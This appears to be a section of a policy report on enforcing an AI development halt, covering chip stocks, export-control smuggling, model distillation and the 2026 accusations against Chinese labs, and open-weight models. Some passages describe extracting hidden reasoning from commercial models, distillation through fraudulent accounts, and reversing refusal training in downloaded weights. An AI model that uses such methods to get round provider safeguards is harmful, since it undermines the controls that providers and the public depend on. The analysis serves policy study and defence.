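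Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, reported that the total stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, and total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace continues, a halt that starts a year later has to account for 2.6 times as much computing power.

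Individual sites have grown even faster. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would fall short of that trend.

An authority that controlled Nvidia, TSMC and ASML could stop the supply of new chips, but the existing ones would still work. Most would be easy to find, since five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The remaining 29 percent comes to more than 4 million H100-equivalents. If 1 percent of the total 15 million went unregistered and someone gathered those chips in one place, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over five hours. The draft agreement's limit on unmonitored chips is meant to prevent this.

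Old chips will eventually fail, but there is little public evidence on how quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figures are disputed. Obsolescence is better documented. For leading chips, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them is 3.9 years. Developers often move to newer chips while the old ones still work, because the newer ones do more per dollar and per watt. If a halt also stopped the production of better chips, owners would lose that reason to replace working ones, and the stock would shrink mainly through breakdowns.

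Suppose a fraction f of the chips fails each year and no one makes new ones. After t years, (1 − f)^t of the stock is left. If algorithms keep improving by a factor *a*, the remaining chips can do as much as

[a·(1 − f)]^t

times the original stock could at the start. This quantity falls only if f is greater than 1 − 1/a. The table shows it after five years, for a range of assumed failure rates.

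| Chips failing each year | Chips left after 5 years | Effective capacity, a = 1.5 | Effective capacity, a = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 5.9 times | 111 times |
| 10% | 59% | 4.5 times | 85 times |
| 20% | 33% | 2.5 times | 47 times |
| 35% | 12% | 0.9 times | 17 times |

Even if algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year (a = 1.5), a third of the chips would have to fail annually to cancel the gain. Half the stock would then be gone in under two years, which seems unlikely because the hardware lasts several years. Breakdowns might become more frequent as chips age and spare parts run out, and a halt that nearly stopped algorithmic research would change the result. Without either change, waiting for the hardware to wear out won't enforce a halt.

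### Export controls as a test

The American attempt to keep advanced AI chips from China is the closest existing test of whether governments can keep chips from a determined buyer. The United States restricted exports of these chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

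The researchers estimated that number in two ways. They first used evidence from the export side, where indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. Some of the allegations may be false, and the researchers assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, so they adjusted the figure to 530,000. They then multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the amount each sells and got about 700,000. The assumed detection rate draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the total is accurate only to within a factor of two or three. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, fall in the same range but share some of the same data and methods. Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024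 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

A few large cases account for most of the known volume. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. No court has established where the rest went. The research group C4ADS (2026) examined six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate how many chips smugglers have diverted.

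Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. That premium is too small to deter a buyer whose legal alternative is Nvidia's H20, because even at double the price, the company's GB200 offers nearly three times the H20's peak performance per dollar.

Export controls may still have limited the scale of Chinese computing. Since 2022, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's data center at Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. China has also restricted some imports, so American policy does not explain the whole gap.

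A halt that China joined would have a large advantage over export controls, because police in both China and the United States would be looking for people selling restricted chips. Reselling those chips is now legal in China, so vendors there can advertise. A halt could tolerate much less leakage, however. Losing 3 percent of the world's chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents, hardly affects a policy meant to preserve an American lead, but that many would supply about 320 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3.

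### The present rules on sales to China

American policy has both loosened and tightened in 2026. In January the Commerce Department eased its review of applications for licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the chips a seller exports may have at most half the total processing power of those it ships to American customers, and the seller must name certain customers who will use them remotely. The importer must also vet its own users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

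In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. According to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), each company may have up to 100,000 of the chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler has since pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

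Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller files reports. Sellers with pending deals have 90 days to get the new licenses, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

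*US Takes Aim at Southeast Asian Data Centers* (Park, 2026) reports that the threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A customer with that many could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks and repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in five months. The rule may keep Chinese companies from renting enough chips to train a frontier model. But a halt with a cap as low as the draft agreement's would need a far lower threshold that applied to customers from every country.

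## Training on the outputs of stronger models

A developer who can't afford the computation normally needed to train a strong model can sometimes use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Large AI companies routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of their own products. A newcomer can do it with a competitor's product, paying for the teacher's answers but not for its training.

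### How distillation works

The original method copies probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose that after "She poured the tea into a", a teacher scores "cup" at 6, "mug" at 3 and "bowl" at 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 1 percent. At T = 3 they soften to 64, 24 and 12 percent, which makes it easier to see that "mug" is a better guess than "bowl". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student to match these softened probabilities. Where the correct answer is known, the student learns from that too:

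L = λ·T²·H(teacher, student) + (1 − λ)·H(correct answer, student)

H is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch. The first term compares the two models at the high temperature, and the second uses T = 1. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the factor T² keeps that balance roughly steady when T changes.

A stronger teacher does not always help. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) found that more accurate image classifiers often made worse teachers, because small student models could not imitate them.

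Customers of a commercial model usually get its text and, at most, the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. The teacher and student may also divide text into tokens differently, in which case their probabilities would not correspond. Outsiders therefore usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's text, as they would on text written by a person.

The s1 project (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) shows the whole process on a small scale. The researchers collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. For each one, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking produced an answer and a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that leads to it. They then discarded badly formatted examples and questions that ordinary models could already solve, and chose 1,000 of the rest across many subjects. They used these to fine-tune a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.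 The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which costs about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

Training on finished text has a weakness. The student only practices continuing good work, so its own mistakes lead it into situations that the examples never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts and the teacher grades them. A developer with access to both models' probabilities can grade every token, by training the student to lower the average of

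log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

over text that the student wrote itself. This steers the student away from tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 8-billion-weight student. The student began at 55 percent on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. A customer who receives only text from the teacher can use a coarser version, in which the teacher grades whole answers and the student trains on the grades.

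### What imitation copies

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a model that made distillation look almost free. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 training examples generated by one of its models, then spent less than $100 fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

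For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained a range of small models on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed a large gap, which more imitation data barely narrowed. The models had copied ChatGPT's confident style, and the raters had mistaken it for ability. Starting from a better base model, the product of pre-training, narrowed the gap much more. The researchers concluded that companies could protect an advantage by pre-training strong base models, although a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy a product's behavior.

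Two years later, reasoning models gave a different result. DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning traces filtered for correct answers, and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8 percent for R1, which has about 20 times as many weights. The same 32-billion-weight base model scored only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The s1 student rose from 26.7 percent to 50 percent, and to 56.7 percent when the researchers forced it to reason for longer. A student trained on all 59,029 examples took more than 50 times as much computation to train and solved only one more question.

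These results are more consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' findings than they seem. The later students started from much stronger base models. Since 1,000 examples are far too few to teach mathematics from scratch, the traces more likely taught the students to use knowledge they already had from pre-training. Traces also show a method that the student can copy, whereas ChatGPT's short answers mostly showed the result. The 2024 exam was public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the base models may have seen some of the questions, which could have raised the scores.

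### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, uses students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights to fit an equation that predicts a student's loss from its size, the amount of distillation text and the teacher's loss. If a suitable teacher already exists, or if one teacher will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary pre-training up to an amount of computation that grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, the advantage disappears. If a developer would have to train a teacher to make a single student, ordinary training is the better use of the same computation.

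During a halt, distillation would be worthwhile because the teacher models would already exist and be paid for. It would help most where the compute budget is small relative to the size of the model, as it is for many of the developers a halt would try to keep below the frontier. However, Apple's student models learned from their teachers' full output probabilities, so a developer who can only buy text would probably gain less.

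### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records.

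The same month, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model.

The American government took up the complaint in April, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale and of using banned Nvidia chips. Within hours, OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot's new Kimi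 K3 had trained on his company's outputs (The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the charge, some of whom pointed to the model's technical innovations.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the most detailed public accusation. Their joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three laboratories that Anthropic named. It alleges that the six extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness," and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no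 direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns.

At the end of September, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July and tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the operation to Moonshot.

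None of the six companies named in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied a day after the advisory's release that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Chinese officials had taken a similar position in private talks in Chengdu in July, when they told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report on those talks, also describes more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that show distillation spreading from academic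 experiments into ordinary industrial use. Many of these projects are openly published. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

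The advisory calls the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, and lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1. At least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek had released both models. They could have contributed to later updates, but not to the training run that cost $5.6 million. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text deliberately.

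The alleged volumes also limit what distillation can explain. Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. If each of MiniMax's exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total was 13 billion tokens, which would have cost about $195,000 at the $15 per million that Anthropic then charged for output from its mid-range model. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 1,000 times as many. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, a data set that small could not have given a model its general knowledge of language and the world. Laboratories that build their own base models still have to pay for pre-training, and the efficient architectures described earlier come from published research.

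But a small amount of text can still be valuable, as s1 showed with 1,000 examples. Developers add skills in coding and using software tools mostly after pre-training, and MiniMax's switch to another model within a day suggests that it needed the data. Models can also learn to reason without reasoning traces from a teacher. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to raise its V3 base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 71 percent. Distillation therefore probably explains a good part of how quickly some Chinese laboratories caught up in particular skills, but little of how they trained strong base models cheaply. A firmer estimate would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the laboratories could do.

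Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut American chip export controls. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them because doing it at scale also requires advanced chips. Pre-training the base model and long reinforcement learning do require them, but the copying itself depends on them much less. At the rate of V3's pre-training run, training once on 13 billion tokens would take about 2,300 chip-hours and cost less than $5,000.

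### Defenses and their record

Providers can check who their customers are and look for accounts that act together. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to the legal and security journal Just Security. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, but had already answered millions of requests. No provider can see all of a campaign that is spread over several companies, so both Anthropic and the American agencies want providers to share information.

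A second defense is to hide the model's reasoning and show customers only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats exact reasoning traces as especially important to protect. In the company's experiments on coding and defensive security tasks, models trained on exact traces outperformed models trained on summaries, as O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. On OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

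That is a large improvement, but only against the attacks OpenAI thought to include. A determined distiller may also need very few successes. If 0.2 percent of attempts worked, half a million attempts would yield 1,000 traces, as many as s1 used. That many attempts would be expensive and conspicuous, so hiding the reasoning works best alongside account checks. Hiding it also hurts honest customers, who O'Shei says need the reasoning to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong.

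The third defense is to make the answers less useful for training. The American agencies advise providers to alter their responses to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning. "Antidistillation Sampling" (Savani et al., 2025) found that small changes in how a teacher model chooses its words could reduce what a student model learned from its solutions to math problems, though they also made the teacher somewhat less accurate. There is no comparable public evidence from a commercial service. Providers could also give legitimate customers worse answers by mistake, since a company that runs large evaluations or buys a lot of code can look like a distiller, and the company would have no way of knowing.

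A halt could strengthen these defenses by requiring every provider to verify its customers, or by closing access to the most capable models altogether. Neither measure could prevent training on the outputs of a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Whether a student stops at its teacher's level

The argument that distillation is harmless to a halt starts from the training objective. A student that learns only by imitation has the lowest possible loss when it behaves exactly like its teacher, so training does not push it to do better. Under a halt, the best teacher would be the best model that existed when the halt took effect. Distillation could bring many developers closer to that model's level, but not past it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers described the same limit when they warned that relying heavily on distillation leaves developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

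A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. A developer who can check answers can sample several from the teacher and keep only the correct ones. If the teacher solves a problem 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94 percent, and a student trained on the correct answers may become more reliable than the teacher. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers, as the American agencies say the Chinese laboratories try to do. It may also already have abilities that its teacher lacks. OpenAI researchers (Burns and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and the result performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, because the weak labels only had to bring out abilities GPT-4 had gained in pre-training.

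These effects create little ability that neither model already had. Reinforcement learning can add more, because it rewards any attempt that works, even one the teacher would not have made. A distilled student is a cheap starting point because it already succeeds often enough to learn from the rewards. In 2025, the Chinese company Skywork tested this by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student. The resulting model, Skywork-OR1, slightly outscored the student's teacher, R1, on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. All the students in this table began as Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights.

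| Model | Method | 2024 AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 reasoning traces | 50.0% (56.7% with longer reasoning) |
| DeepSeek's experiment without a teacher | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek's distilled student | About 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | The same student, then reinforcement learning | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 79.8% |

The margin over R1 is less than one question on a 30-question exam, and the two models were about equal in coding. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can check the answers. Still, the student model scored higher than its teacher at a twentieth of the size.

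The extra training can be cheap. In another 2025 project, DeepScaleR, researchers raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's smallest student, which has 1.5 billion weights, from 28.8 to 43.1 percent for about $4,500, using 3,800 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave unmonitored could do the same work in about three days, using less than 0.2 percent of the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Whether a cap on computation can catch such projects therefore depends on whether it counts the teacher's training compute along with the student's. If it does, anyone who fine-tunes a model on Grok 4's answers exceeds the cap at once. If it counts only the student's, a developer can gain much of the capability that 5×10^26 FLOP of training produced and still have nearly the whole allowance left.

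Surpassing R1 is easier than surpassing the best models at the time of a future halt would be. R1 was DeepSeek's first full reasoning model and left much room for improvement. The leading companies now put far more reinforcement learning into their models, so a student that started close to their level would have fewer easy gains left. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own experiments that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the present limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A halt that restricted both pre-training and reinforcement learning would leave distillers little room to surpass the frontier, whereas one that restricted only pre-training would let them start near it and keep improving.

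## Open-weight releases and the delay behind the frontier

A developer who distills a rival's model still has to train a student model. An open-weight release removes that step because the developer publishes the finished weights for anyone to download. Anyone can then have that model's abilities for little more than the cost of running it.

### What a release provides

An open-weight release contains the model's weights and the small files that load them. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly six times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. At $2 per chip-hour, that much compute would cost about $9 million. Downloading the model is free, and the user can then fine-tune it, add scaffolding, compress it for a smaller machine or use it to train other models.

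An open-weight release provides a trained model but not the means of making it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that add the training data and code, as the Allen Institute does with Olmo. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Without the data and code, a recipient can't repeat the training run or change a decision made early in it. Training also requires chips and experienced staff, which a release does not provide.

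According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company built K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. K3's weights had been public since the summer, so anyone could have started from the same model, but few others had the computation or the practice tasks that Moonshot used.

### Why no one can recall a release

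A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor and ban customers, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that a developer permanently loses these options by releasing the weights. People can copy the files, share them and run them on machines that no one monitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights, which take up 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits each and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

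Developers' loss of control over open-weight models matters more as those models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A closed provider that learned of this could block such requests the same day, but Z.ai can't block them on copies of the model that others run.

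Developers can build some safeguards into the weights themselves. The usual one is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but does not remove its ability to fulfil them. AISI warns that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily, and its testers found that safeguards barely hindered their evaluations of recent open models.

Moonshot tried to limit the ability instead. Before training K3.1 Pro it removed material related to cyberattacks, with the stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

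| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

Removing data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot kept general coding skills in the model, which make up much of hacking. One company's restraint also has a limited effect, since anyone who wanted a better hacking model than K3.1 Pro could already download DeepSeek's. Removing data should still be harder to undo than refusal training, because anyone modifying the model has to supply the missing knowledge.

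### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The closed model counted as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the benchmark data.

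The average delay was four months, or 8 points on the index. The 5 percent test is lenient, and when the researchers required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the delay grew to six months. In October 2025, they had estimated a delay of three months, or about 7 points, for the period since January 2023. The change is small, and the two estimates cover periods of very different lengths.

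Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simpler method and a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each major open release, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between the two release dates.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
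| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

An open model's delay behind the frontier is smallest when measured on its release day. By December 3, a month after its release, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its delay had grown from 64 to 93 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between open releases, which is one reason to expect its figures to be higher than those measured on release day.

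The choice of index matters too. The software developer Simon Willison noted that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its October launch on Artificial Analysis's other index, the Intelligence Index. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka avoided that index for comparisons over time because its set of tests changes between versions.

Studies disagree on whether open models are catching up with the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores, puts the delay at nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and between two and three and a half months for recent leading open models. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 separate benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

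A model released a few months after a frontier model can match its benchmark scores with far less training compute. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index less than seven months after Grok 4's release, with about 1/86 of the estimated training compute. Even at the fastest rate of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, a reduction that large would take more than two years. Those rates cover only pre-training, whereas K2.5 also benefited from newer post-training and perhaps from distillation. Grok 4 was also inefficient. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute, though the compute estimates for both closed models are speculative. Still, formulas based on pre-training can greatly overstate how long a later developer needs to match a particular model's benchmark scores.

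### Long and unfamiliar tasks

Public benchmark scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because the models' developers work harder to raise public scores. In the 17-benchmark comparison, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

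Other tests in 2026 gave similar results. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, a task developers are unlikely to have trained for. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

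AISI tested models on both short and long cybersecurity tasks. On 70 short problems, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it ten times in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short problems, but in the network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released.

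AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. Both delays were below or near the low end of the six-to-ten-month range AISI had measured for models released during most of 2025. The American government's testing center, CAISI, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

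Mozilla's result is more favorable to open models. It is based on METR's estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete in 50% of attempts, with length measured by the time a person would need. Open models were about 4.4 months behind. Since the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, the best closed model could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla found that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would disappear in about 11 months, but this forecast is weak because it relies on a small difference between two short trends.

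A fair estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by three to four months on familiar public tests. For unfamiliar tasks and hacking, six months or more is a safer estimate. Both figures compare only released models. Closed developers sometimes keep their best systems private, and the delay behind those systems is longer.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the gap could widen because a company that runs its own service can train continually on its users' reactions. A developer whose users run the model elsewhere does not see those reactions.

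### When frontier ability fits on one graphics card

The leading open models need expensive servers, but smaller ones can run on a graphics card made for video games. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that these smaller models matched frontier performance within a year.

A rough comparison of scores suggests that in early 2026, a model small enough for a high-end gaming card was about ten to twelve months behind the frontier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. That is between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released a year earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months earlier. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes, so it fits in the 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory on such a card.

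This estimate is uncertain. The index's interval for the model runs from 141 to 151, and compressing the weights to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat. If small models' scores drop as much on private tests as large open models' scores do, the true delay is well over a year. But a card that can run such a model costs a few thousand dollars at most, and the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would not affect its owner.

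### Who releases weights, and why

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Allen Institute and the French company Mistral all released open models in 2025, but that December the newsletter Understanding AI ranked none of them as highly as the best Chinese models. A year later the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

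A company that is behind has good reasons to give its model away. Free weights attract users who would otherwise choose the leader, and outside programmers build tools around the model. Some of those users later pay for hosting or for a better version. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations inspect and secure their own software. Critics think attackers benefit more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the researcher Papadatos as saying that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week the way criminals can.

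Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, describe open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, supported by state policy and capital. Their joint report of November 20, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, also finds that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as frontier models. Those reasons are enough to explain the companies' choices, whatever the Chinese government intends.

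The report's case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one of these models handles roughly 80,000 customer-support exchanges a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

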